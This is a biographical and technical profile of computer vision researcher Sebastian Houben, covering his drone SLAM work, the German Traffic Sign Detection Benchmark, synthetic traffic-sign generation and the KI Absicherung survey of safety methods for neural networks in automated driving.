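# Sebastian Houben: his career and work, from traffic sign detection to the safety of neural networks in driving

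## Education, posts and fields of work

Sebastian Houben is a German computer vision researcher. Since 1 October 2021 he has been Professor for Robot Vision and Machine Learning at Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, a university of applied sciences in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn. Computer vision uses computers to extract information from images, such as where the road runs, whether someone is standing on it, or what a sign shows. Most of Houben's publications apply it to cars, and a smaller number to drones.

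He comes up in discussions of AI safety mainly because of the post he held before the professorship. He worked at Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute for data analysis and machine learning that is also in Sankt Augustin. There he worked on KI Absicherung, a German project on showing that AI perception in cars is safe, and was first author of its 2021 survey of safety methods for neural networks. This work concerns safety in the engineering sense and is largely separate from the debate about AI systems escaping human control. A car's camera system may miss a pedestrian at dusk, for example, and the manufacturer must be able to show beforehand that this will happen rarely enough.

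### Posts from 2004 to 2021

Houben trained in mathematics before he worked with cameras. His CV at the Institut für Neuroinformatik, part of Ruhr-Universität Bochum, begins in 2004 at Research Center Jülich, a large national laboratory west of Cologne. He spent three years there as a mathematical-technical assistant in the Institute of Bio and Nanosystems, a job that combines programming with applied mathematics, and stayed until 2010 as a research member. While working there, he also took a diploma in mathematics between 2007 and 2009 at the University of Hagen, a distance-learning university.

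In 2010 he joined the Bochum institute, again as a research member, and in 2014 he became head of a group. Bochum's computer vision researchers worked on driver assistance, which had to process images in real time with the limited computing power available in a car. The Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Real-Time Computer Vision* page lists Audi, BMW, Bosch, Continental and Volkswagen among former partners. The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark (GTSDB) and Houben's doctoral thesis on wide-angle cameras both date from this period.

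According to his CV, Houben was a postdoctoral researcher in Sven Behnke's Autonomous Intelligent Systems Group at the University of Bonn from 2015 to 2017. Behnke is a roboticist whose team, NimbRo, has won several robot competitions, including RoboCup's humanoid football league, according to the university. Houben may have started the job before completing his doctorate, since he defended his thesis on 20 November 2015 (Houben, 2016, *Image Processing Algorithms for Driver Assistance using Wide Angle Cameras*).

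While at Bonn, he applied to return to Bochum as junior professor of applied computer science, a fixed-term German post for researchers with a doctorate. The Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Colloquium talk by Dr. Sebastian Houben (Univ. Bonn)* announces his lecture for the appointment procedure, "Cameras on Cars and Copters", for Wednesday 14 September. The notice gives no year, but 2016 is the only year of his time in Bonn when that date fell on a Wednesday. He took up the post in 2017.

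After that the dates are less certain. The Bochum CV still has "since 2017" beside the junior professorship, under a heading that already gives the chair at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, and it has no entry for Fraunhofer IAIS. The last Bochum courses under his name were in the winter term of 2019/20. *Characteristics of Monte Carlo Dropout in Wide Neural Networks* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2020), a July 2020 workshop paper with Houben as fourth author, gives his affiliation as Fraunhofer IAIS and acknowledges KI Absicherung as the source of his funding, so he was at IAIS by that summer. The simplest reading is that he moved in the spring, after his last lecture course, but he may have started earlier or held both posts for a while. His ties to Bochum outlasted his teaching, since his list there includes a student's thesis from September 2020 and joint papers from 2021.

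Houben's starting date at Fraunhofer IAIS is unclear, but his profile at the Lamarr Institute (a machine learning institute in which IAIS takes part) lists him as a Senior Data Scientist, project manager of "AI Safeguarding" (KI Absicherung) and coordinator of the area "Trustworthy AI". *The path to secure AI* (Houben and Mock, March 2021) introduced KI Absicherung's overview of safety methods to a wider readership. With thirteen others, Houben also wrote a German guide to assessing AI systems, *Leitfaden zur Gestaltung vertrauenswürdiger Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2021).

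The Lamarr profile still presents the IAIS post as current, but it is out of date. Fraunhofer's publication database lists him as a professor and an IAIS alumnus. The Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems announced in *Prof. Dr. Sebastian Houben joins Autonomous Systems Group* (2021) that he joined the faculty at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg on 1 October, and described his focus as the robustness, reliability and interpretability of systems that use machine learning.

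### Drones at the University of Bonn

Houben worked mainly on flying robots only during his two years with Behnke. A small drone inside a building usually has no satellite signal and often no map. Simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) methods estimate the drone's position and a map of its surroundings together, because each depends on the other.

Houben, Quenzel and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Multi-Camera Visual-Inertial SLAM for Micro Aerial Vehicles*, built on ORB-SLAM, an existing program for a single moving camera. It works roughly like this:

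1. In every image the program picks out distinctive points, such as corners, and computes a short code for each, so that it can find the same point again in another image.
2. It matches these points with those of the previous image and works out from their shifts how the camera has moved. To get rid of false matches, it tries many small random subsets of points and keeps the motion on which most points agree.
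3. It then compares the image with the nearby part of the map, a cloud of points whose positions in space it has already estimated, and corrects the camera's position.
4. If too many points in the image are new, it stores the image as a "keyframe". It finds the distance of new points by triangulation, from the different directions in which the camera saw them.
5. In the background it shifts the keyframes and map points together until each map point, projected back into the images, lands as near as possible to where the camera saw it.
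6. When the camera comes back to a known place, the program recognises the view and spreads the error it has built up over the whole path.

One camera is easily blinded. A close obstacle fills the view, a blank wall offers no corners, and a fast turn sweeps everything out of the frame. A second camera that looks along the axis of the turn, straight down for instance, can go on tracking. The Bonn group therefore extended the program to several cameras, which need not see any part of the scene in common. At each time step it chooses the camera positions that minimise

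Σ ρ(π(p) − x) + λ Σ d(T, T′)

In the first sum, p is a map point, π(p) is where it should appear in the image, and x is where the camera saw it. The function ρ limits the influence of large mismatches. In the second sum, which is new, T is the position and orientation of one camera relative to another, which the researchers measured before the flight. T′ is the current estimate of the same relation, d is the difference between the two, and λ sets the weight of that difference. Because the cameras are rigidly mounted on the frame, motion information from one camera constrains the estimates for the others.

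More cameras also produce more keyframes, and computing time depends on the number of keyframes. Houben and colleagues set two thresholds for the share of a camera's points that the program can match to the map. When one camera falls below the lower threshold, the program stores its image and those of all other cameras below the upper threshold, leaving out cameras whose points still mostly match. Another filter keeps a keyframe in the local map only if it contains at least one point that could plausibly be in the camera's view now. An inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation and acceleration, provides a first estimate of the motion and often makes the slow search in step 2 unnecessary.

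For the first test the group replayed six recorded flights from ETH Zürich, for which a motion capture system had logged the drone's true path. Their program finished five, with an average position error of 0.20 metres. ORB-SLAM2, a newer version of ORB-SLAM that supports stereo cameras, averaged 0.14 metres but lost track on two flights. On the four flights that both completed, the Bonn program averaged about 0.16 metres and ORB-SLAM2 about 0.14. OKVIS was the most robust of the seven systems and the only one to finish all six flights. It was more accurate than the Bonn program on four of the five flights that both completed, but one bad flight raised its average error to 0.22 metres.

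The second test addressed the paper's main question, whether a third camera helps. Across seven flights in a room of 8 by 10 metres, the average error was 0.08 metres with a forward stereo pair plus a downward camera, and 0.09 with the stereo pair alone. Nearly all of the benefit came from a spiralling flight, where the third camera reduced the error from 0.14 to 0.08 metres. On two flights the stereo pair alone did marginally better. According to the paper, the extra camera seldom matters, and the map is good enough to plan a route at a moderate distance from obstacles but not close to them. *Redesigning SLAM for Arbitrary Multi-Camera Systems* (2020) also starts from the observation that extra cameras improve accuracy and robustness but make image processing much more complicated.

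A year later the group took a drone outdoors to the Mohamed Bin Zayed International Robotics Challenge (MBZIRC), where it had to land on a golf cart driving a figure of eight at 15 km/h. Beul, Houben and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Autonomous Landing on a Moving Target at MBZIRC*, describe a drone with two cameras, magnetic feet and a computer that replanned the flight path 50 times a second. In the first contest it touched down 34 seconds after starting its rotors. A hardware problem with the front camera's USB connection had already forced a restart, and the team's official time of 112 seconds earned third place among 24 entrants. In the Grand Challenge the drone landed in 42 seconds, which, together with two other tasks, won the team first place among 14. The paper describes the landings as consistent, which is a generous description of two landings in four runs, though the team broke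 off one of the other two runs only because it could no longer improve its time.

To find the landing pattern, the program converts the camera image into a view from above, looks for lines of the right width, and searches among them for a circle of known size with a cross inside. The line finder came from a method that Houben and others had developed in Bochum to locate cars by the painted markings of a car park.

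### Detection, classification and learned models

That landing program performs *detection*, which means finding where an object is in an image. *Classification* means deciding what an already located piece of the image shows. For traffic signs, detection finds the sign and classification determines whether it is, say, a speed limit or a stop sign. Many papers call classification "recognition", which invites confusion. A classifier gives one answer for one picture, while a detector has to search a whole street scene that is mostly trees, walls and sky and may contain several signs or none.

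A detector can therefore fail in two ways, by missing a sign or by reporting one that isn't there, so describing its performance takes two numbers. *Precision* is the share of its reports that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the real objects that it finds. Suppose a set of test images contains 100 signs, and a detector reports 90, of which 81 are real. Its precision is 81/90, or 90 percent, and its recall is 81/100, or 81 percent. Detectors attach a confidence score to each report, and an engineer can lower the score at which a report counts. The same detector might then report 160 signs, 96 of them real, which raises recall to 96 percent but lowers precision to 60 percent. In a car, low recall for pedestrians means the system misses people, and low precision means it brakes for shadows. Neither number depends on which objects the detector missed, so both are the same whether four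 missed signs were scattered at random or were all in fog.

The landing pattern was easy to describe in advance because its designers had fixed its shape and size. In the summary of his thesis, Houben distinguished model-based methods, which estimate a few quantities of an object whose form the engineer already knows, from methods influenced by machine learning, which extract the characteristic features from data. Pedestrians vary too much in shape, clothing and posture for model-based methods to work well.

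A deep neural network (DNN) belongs to the second kind. It takes in an image as a grid of numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer outputs the answer, for instance one score for every type of sign. The weights start out random. During training, a program compares the network's answer with the correct label, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After many thousands of such steps, the early layers typically respond to edges and colours and the later ones to larger shapes. No one programs in facts such as a stop sign having eight corners, and the network picks up whatever regularities distinguish the training examples, useful or accidental. If all those examples came from sunny days, training does not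 guarantee correct answers in snow.

A network will still produce a score for any image, so engineers want to know when to distrust it. One common technique, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off a random part of the network, runs the same image through it many times and uses the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. Sicking and colleagues studied this spread inside a network. They proved that in an untrained network of unlimited width the values follow a bell curve. Then they trained a wide network on small pictures of clothing and ran 30,000 passes per image, with a random fifth of the units switched off each time. In the last hidden layer, only about 40 percent of the units still followed the bell curve. Another 40 percent were lopsided, and 20 percent produced extreme values far more often than a bell curve allows. Extreme values were rarest for images from the training set, more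 common for new images and most common for artificial blends of two pictures. Sicking and colleagues hoped to use that pattern to build better uncertainty estimates, but single images within each group differed widely.

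## Traffic signs and vehicle cameras in Bochum

Houben published his first paper on traffic signs in 2011, the year after he came to Bochum. By then, programs could classify a sign fairly reliably once someone had cut it out of the picture, but they were less reliable at detecting signs in the full picture. The first commercial systems covered only certain signs, such as speed limits, and worked only in certain weather and light conditions.

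### Finding circles and triangles by vote

Houben's 2011 paper *A single target voting scheme for traffic sign detection* studies a family of methods that go back to a 1959 technique for analysing bubble chamber pictures in particle physics. A sign has a known outline, so the program only needs to find its centre and size. It starts by computing a gradient at every pixel. This is an arrow that points in the direction in which the image changes fastest, and it is longer where the change is sharper, as at an edge.

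Each edge pixel then votes for the shapes it could belong to. Each vote is for one combination of a centre x and a radius r, and the combinations with the most votes are the most likely signs. If a pixel lies on a circle, the centre must be somewhere along the line of the pixel's gradient, but it could be at any distance and on either side. The radial symmetry detector, the classic method for circles, therefore casts votes on both sides at every radius. The regular polygon detector has to spread its votes further, because a pixel could be anywhere along a straight side. Nearly all these votes are wrong, and in a cluttered street they can add up to false peaks.

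Houben combined the minimum number of edge pixels needed to determine each shape. For a circle, the gradient lines of two edge pixels cross at the centre, and the distance from the centre to either pixel is the radius. A triangle needs three pixels, one on each side. Lines through these pixels along the sides cross at the corners, and the average of the three corners is the centre. Each pair or triple casts a single vote. In one street scene, the radial symmetry detector cast 878,601 votes and Houben's circle detector cast 4,449.

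Trying every combination would take far too long, since 10,000 edge pixels form about 167 billion triples. Houben's program tests fewer combinations by assuming that signs stand upright. For a circle, it pairs only pixels in the same image column whose gradients mirror each other. For a triangle, it looks for a mirrored pair in the same row, then for a third pixel in a column between them.

Votes also differ in weight. For a triangle with gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃ at its three pixels, the weight is

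ln(1 + ‖g₁‖) · ln(1 + ‖g₂‖) · ln(1 + ‖g₃‖)

and for a circle the third factor drops out. Because of the logarithm, one very sharp edge cannot dominate: raising a gradient from 1 to 100 multiplies the vote by less than seven. Because the factors multiply, one faint edge weakens the whole vote.

Houben tested the scheme on 847 street images from Paris with 176 circular and 27 triangular signs, and it roughly matched the best older methods. With his best colour filter it found 91 percent of the circles, against 90 percent for the radial symmetry detector. It found 78 percent of the triangles, against 74 percent for the best older method, a difference of one sign. When both methods ignored edges that ran in the wrong direction for an upright triangle, each found 81 percent.

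The colour filter made a much bigger difference. Houben took the typical colours of 50 red and 54 blue signs from Bochum, computed how likely each pixel was to have such a colour, and looked for edges in the resulting map. With ordinary brightness edges instead, his scheme found only 62 percent of the circles and 26 percent of the triangles. He wrote that all the methods benefited strongly from weighted votes, but this is a slight overstatement, since the radial symmetry detector scored 90 percent with or without them.

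The test counted a sign as found if it was among the ten strongest candidates in its image, and it did not penalize false alarms. The experiment therefore measured recall but not precision.

### The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark

Research groups had been testing their detectors on different and often small collections of images, so nobody could say which method was best. *Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images* (Houben et al., 2013) offered a common test, the German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark (GTSDB). Houben wrote the paper with Johannes Stallkamp, Jan Salmen, Marc Schlipsing and Christian Igel. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik, Salmen and Schlipsing both led the Bochum group at different times, and Igel had been a junior professor at the institute before he moved to Copenhagen in 2010.

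GTSDB consists of 900 images with 1,206 signs. The group took them from recordings made on several drives near Bochum in spring and autumn 2010, in towns, in the countryside and on motorways. Earlier collections were mostly continuous video from a single day, in which the same sign turns up again and again. In GTSDB nearly every sign appears once. A random split put 600 images with 846 signs into the training set and 300 images with 360 signs into the test set. The competition had three categories:

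- prohibitory signs, which are round and white with a red border;
- danger signs, which are triangular and white with a red border;
- mandatory signs, which are round and blue.

A detector outputs rectangles, so the organisers needed a rule for when a rectangle is close enough to the true one. They used the Jaccard coefficient, J = area of the intersection / area of the union, and required at least 0.6. Suppose a sign fills a box of 40 by 40 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000, so J is 0.6 and the detection counts. With a shift of 11 pixels, J is 1,160 / 2,040, or about 0.57, and the detection does not count. For the smallest signs, 16 pixels wide, the largest allowed shift is 4 pixels.

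Eighteen teams submitted more than 110 results in early 2013. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how precision changes as a detector reports more candidates. A score of 100 percent means the detector can find every sign in the category without any false alarms. The table lists the three best teams and three existing methods that Houben and his co-authors ran for comparison.

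| Area under the curve, in percent | Prohibitory | Danger | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team wgy@HIT501 | 100 | 99.91 | 100 |
| Team visics | 100 | 100 | 96.98 |
| Team LITS1 | 100 | 98.85 | 92 |
| Viola-Jones | 90.81 | 46.26 | 44.87 |
| HOG + LDA | 70.33 | 35.94 | 12.01 |
| Houben's 2011 voting scheme | 26.09 | 30.41 | 12.86 |

Viola-Jones is a general object detector best known for finding faces. It runs a series of quick tests on light and dark areas and discards most of the image early. HOG + LDA describes each part of the image by the directions of its edges and applies a simple linear classifier. The method designed for traffic signs came last in two categories and second to last in the third, although Houben and colleagues had expected it to beat the general ones. They reported that Viola-Jones had clearly outperformed it.

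The stricter rules explain part of the drop from 91 percent in Paris. Even at a precision of 10 percent, with nine false alarms for every correct report, the voting scheme found only 55.3 percent of the prohibitory signs, 65.1 percent of the danger signs and 34.7 percent of the mandatory ones. The earlier test, in 2011, accepted errors of up to 45 percent in the radius. A centred box that is 40 percent too wide and too tall would have passed that test, but its overlap is only 0.51. The two sets of images also differ, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the rules.

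The three leading teams each trained a classifier on hand-designed features, such as edge directions and colour, rather than using a deep neural network.

The perfect scores show that daytime detection of these types of sign was close to solved for images like the training images. The test images came from the same drives and camera, and included dusk but not night or winter. The sample was also small for a safety claim. A detector that misses one sign in 120 would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding all of 360 signs, and each category contained fewer than 360. The program by wgy@HIT501, which had perfect scores in two categories, took several seconds per image, too slow for a moving car.

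People often confuse GTSDB with the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) of 2011. GTSRB tests the classification of 43 types of sign, using more than 50,000 images that each show a single sign. It does not test whether a system can find signs in a street scene. Stallkamp, Schlipsing, Salmen and Igel are its authors, and Houben helped label the images. The final ranking in the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* puts a group of neural networks first, with 99.46 percent correct, ahead of human test subjects with 98.84 percent. The confusion is understandable because both benchmarks came from the same group, and the institute's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* (2013) announced GTSDB as the successor to GTSRB.

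### The doctoral thesis on wide-angle cameras

Houben's best-known work in Bochum is on traffic signs, but his doctoral thesis, advised by Gregor Schöner and Rolf Würtz, was on wide-angle cameras. Many cars already had four of these, one at the front, one at the back and one on each side mirror. A computer combined their images into a view of the car from above to help with parking. In his summary of the thesis, he argued that laser, radar and other special sensors made driver assistance too expensive for most cars, and that better algorithms might get similar information from cheap cameras.

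One part of the thesis describes how to measure the angle between a car and its trailer with the rear camera. The average error was below 2 degrees, which is accurate enough to help a driver reverse or to warn that the trailer is starting to swing. Another part describes a program that locates a car in a roofed parking deck, where satellite navigation is not available. Starting from a rough position, the program compared the painted parking lines in the camera images with an accurate map of them. It tracked the car with an error below 10 centimetres in position and 2 degrees in direction.

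In the thesis, Houben also used pairs of these cameras to measure distance. *Topview Stereo* combines the front camera with one of the mirror cameras, about two metres away. Each camera covers 170 degrees, and their views overlap by about 100 degrees. To calculate the distance to a point in the overlap, the computer finds the point in both images and compares its direction from each camera. Stereo programs usually simplify the search by flattening the two images so that matching points lie in the same row, but flattening a fisheye image distorts it badly near the edge. Houben instead arranged the rows by viewing angle on a sphere.

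Matching was still difficult because the cameras were so far apart. One image might show the side of a parked car and the other mostly its front, and the same detail could be sharp in one and blurred in the other. Houben compared large patches of 23 by 23 pixels and penalised sudden jumps in estimated distance from one pixel to the next, which made the result more stable but less detailed.

On drives towards parked cars, the system first detected the car at an average distance of 16.1 metres and lost it at 5.8 metres. Between those distances it found the car in 93 percent of the images, with an average error of 0.42 metres. Houben put the useful range at 5 to 15 metres. The program processed one pair of images every four seconds. A car at 10 km/h travels 11 metres in that time, more than the 10 metres the useful range spans. Houben thought thorough optimisation could make the program fast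 enough for real-time use, since it did not yet use several processors or a graphics card.

Houben also worked on using cameras in a parking garage to track cars. The Institut für Neuroinformatik lists papers on this from 2014 and 2015, written with André Ibisch and others. From 2018 to 2021 he published three papers with Thomas Barowski and Magdalena Szczot on recognising the parts and position of other vehicles.

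### Synthetic traffic signs

As junior professor, Houben returned to traffic signs, this time to work on the shortage of training images. A classifier needs many examples of every sign, but some signs are so rare that photographing enough of them at night, in snow or covered in moss would take far too long. Dominic Spata, then a master's student in the group, wrote his 2018 thesis on generating such images by computer. Spata, Horn and Houben published the results in 2019 in *Generation of Natural Traffic Sign Images Using Domain Translation*. Daniela Horn had also written her master's thesis in the group and co-authored all the papers on synthetic signs.

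Their method starts from official drawings of traffic signs. A program tilts each drawing at random, to mimic the view from a passing car, and puts it on a background of one random colour. A neural network, the generator, then makes the result look like a photograph. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real images from generated ones. The two train in alternation, so each improvement in one makes the task harder for the other. Houben called them "sparring partners, of sorts" in *Driving school for computers* (2019), an article by RUB's press office.

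This rivalry alone would not be enough. The generator could fool the discriminator by answering every drawing with a convincing picture of some other sign, and the image would then carry the wrong label. The group therefore used a cycle-consistent network, or CycleGAN, which also trains a generator for the opposite direction. If G turns a drawing d into a photograph and F turns a photograph p into a drawing, training also tries to keep

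|F(G(d)) − d| + |G(F(p)) − p|

small, where the bars stand for the total difference between two images. A drawing that has gone through both networks should come back unchanged, which is only possible if the photograph still shows the same sign. The method does not need matching pairs of drawings and photographs.

To evaluate the images, Spata and his co-authors trained classifiers on about 19,300 real, generated or drawn signs and tested every classifier on real photographs from GTSRB. One classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes using a fixed set of features, in this case edge directions. The other was a convolutional network, the usual type of deep neural network for images.

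| Correct answers, in percent | Real | Generated | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 87.97 | 79.27 | 56.17 |
| Convolutional network | 95.42 | 87.57 | 13.24 |

Both classifiers lost about 8 or 9 percentage points of accuracy when they were trained on generated images. The convolutional network's error rate rose from 4.6 to 12.4 percent. Spata and colleagues concluded that real images produce better and more stable classifiers, and recommended generated ones as a supplement, especially for signs without photographs. They also cited two other groups whose networks had done about as well when trained only on synthetic signs, so the loss may be due more to this generator than to synthetic data in general. According to *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), which presents a newer synthetic collection, measuring such gaps will become more important in practice because the EU's AI Act classes safety components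 in road traffic as high-risk.

Horn and Houben (2020), in *Fully Automated Traffic Sign Substitution in Real-World Images for Large-Scale Data Augmentation*, blamed the generated backgrounds. The generator produced vegetation more often than buildings and often left out the pole, which turned out to be a useful clue for a classifier. Their new program kept the background of a real photograph and replaced only the sign. It used the CycleGAN to turn the photograph into a drawing, worked out the angle of the sign, inserted another at the same angle, turned the result back into a photograph and blended it into the original scene. The replacement had to belong to the same category, so a warning sign could replace only another warning sign.

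When trained on the same number of generated images for each sign as in 2019, the SVM now scored 81.17 percent, compared with 88.01 percent when trained on real data. With 5,000 generated images per sign, it reached 84.70 percent, but that training set was about eleven times as large as the real one. The best result, 89.75 percent, came from adding generated images to all the real photographs until every sign had the same number of images.

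The method did particularly well on some signs that the generator had never seen in training. When Horn and Houben replaced all real training images of the "slippery road" sign with generated ones, accuracy on real photographs of that sign rose from 67.11 to 94.74 percent. The gain did not come from using more images, since 240 generated images, the same number as the real ones, did as well as 449. But replacing one sign's images could lower accuracy on another. When they replaced the images of the "no entry for trucks" sign with 5,000 generated ones, accuracy on the sign that ends an overtaking ban fell from 84.85 to 63.64 percent. They attributed the drop to the imbalanced training set, but that can only be part of the reason, since accuracy also fell, to 72.73 percent, with 210 generated images, the same number as the real ones.

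Some generated images showed a crooked sign or the wrong symbol. *Automated Selection of High-Quality Synthetic Images for Data-Driven Machine Learning* (2021), by Horn and Janssen with Houben as third author, tested four measures for automatically removing such images from a set of 215,000. The best measure applied Monte Carlo dropout to a network trained on real signs and scored each image by the share of passes that gave the correct answer. With the lowest-scoring images removed, the SVM needed only 40 percent of the set to match its original accuracy, and the convolutional network only 5 percent. But the measure depends on a network already trained on real photographs of the sign. The paper left open whether it would work for entirely new signs, for which synthetic images would be most useful.

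## The KI Absicherung project and the survey of safety methods

Carmakers have established procedures for showing that ordinary software is safe. Engineers write down what a program must do and check the code against that list. This doesn't work for a neural network that detects pedestrians, because the network learns from examples instead of following written rules. From July 2019 to June 2022, the partners in KI Absicherung tried to develop a procedure that would work for such networks.

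According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the project had a budget of 41 million euros, of which the German economics ministry paid 19.2 million. Volkswagen led the consortium, and Fraunhofer IAIS was deputy leader and scientific coordinator. The 24 partners included Audi, BMW, Opel, Bosch, Continental and several universities. The project was part of a government strategy to keep German carmakers ahead in automated driving.

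The project used pedestrian detection as its test case. *AI assurance*, by Fraunhofer IKS, a sister institute of IAIS, describes five subprojects. The first developed the detectors and the second generated artificial street scenes. The third collected and assessed methods for dealing with the networks' weaknesses, and the fourth built the safety argument. The fifth handled management and talks with standards bodies. If a detector could not meet every requirement at all times, the fourth group wanted to state the remaining risks openly and include them in the argument.

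The partners trained and tested their detectors mainly on artificial images, as Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Absicherung* (2020) explains. The computer that generates a scene has the position of every pedestrian in it. But Houben's work with synthetic traffic signs in Bochum had shown that artificial images cannot fully replace real ones.

### Houben's role in the project

In early 2020 Houben took over the project lead "within" Fraunhofer IAIS, according to his biography in Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben (2022), *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving*, so he managed the institute's share of the work. The same book names Stephan Scholz of Volkswagen as leader of the whole project and Michael Mock, Houben's colleague at IAIS, as its scientific leader. Houben's Lamarr profile calls him the project's manager, which can be misread as leader of the whole project. Mock's profile, below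 the article he and Houben wrote in 2021, describes Mock as leading the consortium with Volkswagen.

The "Trustworthy AI" area that Houben coordinated belonged to the Lamarr Institute, not to KI Absicherung. He became a professor nine months before the project ended. The book, whose preface is dated November 2021, still lists him as IAIS project lead, so he may not have handed over the job immediately.

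### The 2021 survey and its authors

Houben's main publication from the project is its survey of safety methods, *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021). It has 41 authors from 16 companies, universities and research institutes. The chapters and most of their sections list who wrote them, but the closing discussion does not. Houben's name is only on the introduction, which he wrote with Mock, Joachim Sicking of IAIS, Timo Sämann of the supplier Valeo and Gesina Schwalbe of Continental.

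Tim Fingscheidt, a professor in Braunschweig and one of the survey's 41 authors, wrote in the preface to the 2022 book that Houben had prepared the survey with many of the project's partners. Houben therefore seems to have organised the survey as well as introduced it, but other people made the technical judgements in its nine method chapters. The book version omits the chapter signatures, so it is easy to credit him with too much.

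Nine of the other authors also worked at IAIS. Mock introduced the chapter on uncertainty, and Maram Akila introduced the one on combining several models. Sicking wrote about Monte Carlo dropout, which he had studied with Akila and Houben the year before. Julia Rosenzweig wrote about differences between training data and the conditions a system meets in use.

### From insufficiency to safety argumentation

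The introduction defines the survey's main terms. An *insufficiency* is a weakness built into a network, such as overconfidence. It can cause a *safety concern* in the car or other machine that uses the network. In the 2022 version of the survey, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues define safety concerns as properties that rule out a system's use because no argument or experiment can help assess the remaining risk. A *safety mechanism* is any feasible method that addresses one or more of these concerns. A mechanism may therefore be useful even if it removes no danger, as long as it helps engineers measure the danger. A *safety metric* measures how well a mechanism addresses the concerns, and a *safety argumentation* uses such evidence to make the case that the whole system is safe enough.

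Overconfidence shows how the terms fit together. In their section of the survey, Fabian Küppers and Anselm Haselhoff call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

for every value of p between 0 and 1. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, for example, 90 should be correct. Modern networks tend to get fewer right than their confidence suggests. A common metric for the gap is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a program sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and computes

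ECE = Σ (n / N) · |a − c|

where the sum runs over the groups, n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, a is the share of correct answers in the group, and c is the group's average confidence. Suppose a network gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 80 are correct, and 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 55 are correct. The two gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.075.

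Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce this error. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 lowers the confidence of the top answer but leaves the order of the answers unchanged. If the ECE then falls on new images, the engineers have one piece of evidence for their safety argumentation. They must still show that the car responds sensibly to the confidence, such as by slowing down early enough when confidence is low.

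A detector can also score well on the metric despite a serious fault. In their March 2021 article, Houben and Mock imagined a detector that finds every woman and no man. If it examines 50 women and 50 men and gives a confidence of 0.5 each time, it is right in half the cases, so its confidence is correct overall and its ECE is zero. But its confidence should be 1 for women and 0 for men. The example is simplified, because a real detector reports no confidence for a person it misses. Still, problems like this are why Houben and Mock wanted confidence to match the error rate locally as well as globally.

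Küppers and Haselhoff describe a stricter metric for detectors that also accounts for the type of object and the position and size of its box. This would reveal a detector that is overconfident about small, distant pedestrians. It would not necessarily reveal the fault in Houben and Mock's example, since women and men both count as pedestrians and can appear anywhere in the image. Engineers would have to think of comparing women with men, and of checking people in wheelchairs or in carnival costume separately.

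### The nine method chapters

The first method chapter, on **dataset optimization**, deals with poor performance on data that differs from the training data. Rosenzweig's example is a self-driving car that comes across a bicycle race or a carnival. One remedy is to train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct normal images. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so a large error can serve as a warning. Other methods look for scenes that make a network fail. For instance, the testing program DeepTest changes the contrast of a road image and checks that a driving network's steering angle stays the same.

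**Robust training** is meant to keep small changes in an image, such as noise or different weather, from changing the network's output. One method adds a penalty during training whenever the network responds differently to a clean image and an altered copy. Nikhil Kapoor of Volkswagen complained that researchers had tested most such methods on small image classification datasets and rarely on detection. He warned that engineers could become overconfident in their networks without thorough tests using the disturbances found on real roads.

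**Adversarial attacks** are deliberate changes that make a network fail. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate how each pixel affects the error and shift every pixel slightly to increase it. Attacks can also be physical. Svetlana Pavlitskaya of the research centre FZI described black and white stickers that had fooled a road sign classifier, and a printed patch that suppressed every detection in an image without covering any of the objects. Training on attacked images was still among the best defences, but it was slow. Kapoor thought that resistance to such attacks might be more a matter of security than of safety, but that resistance to weather and noise was highly relevant to safety.

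The chapter on interpretability concerns networks whose decisions people cannot follow. An attribution map highlights the pixels that most influenced a network's answer. Schwalbe pointed out that if a network classifies a person as asleep because their eyes are closed, the map can mark the eyes but cannot indicate that they are closed. A simpler stand-in model with readable rules can indicate this, but it may not match the network's behaviour. Researchers also had no agreed definition of a good attribution map, so it was hard to tell whether a strange map came from a bad network or a bad method.

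**Uncertainty** methods, including the calibration described above, deal with overconfidence. Sicking called Monte Carlo dropout a workhorse of safe machine learning, but estimated that it multiplies the computing needed for each image by 20 to 100. Using dropout only in the last layer reduces this to a factor of 2 to 10. The method can still assign high confidence to wrong answers.

**Aggregation** combines the outputs of several networks, or one network's outputs for successive video frames, so that one output can compensate for errors in another. The benefit depends on how much the errors differ. Suppose two networks each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million cases, but if the second network misses half of the people the first one misses, this will happen once in 2,000 cases. The second case is more realistic. The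 2022 book by Fingscheidt and colleagues includes a study by Hanno Gottschalk, Matthias Rottmann and Maida Saltagic in which networks trained for the same task made strongly correlated errors, even with independent training data. Using different types of sensor reduced the problem somewhat.

Verification means checking whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking whether those requirements are enough to make it safe. Christian Heinzemann, Schwalbe and Matthias Woehrle reviewed methods that search for failures systematically or prove mathematically that a network has some property. One method is to train several networks for the same task and look for images on which they disagree, but this misses weaknesses they all share. A proof needs a formal description of the possible inputs and of the property, and nobody has a formal description of what makes an image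 contain a pedestrian.

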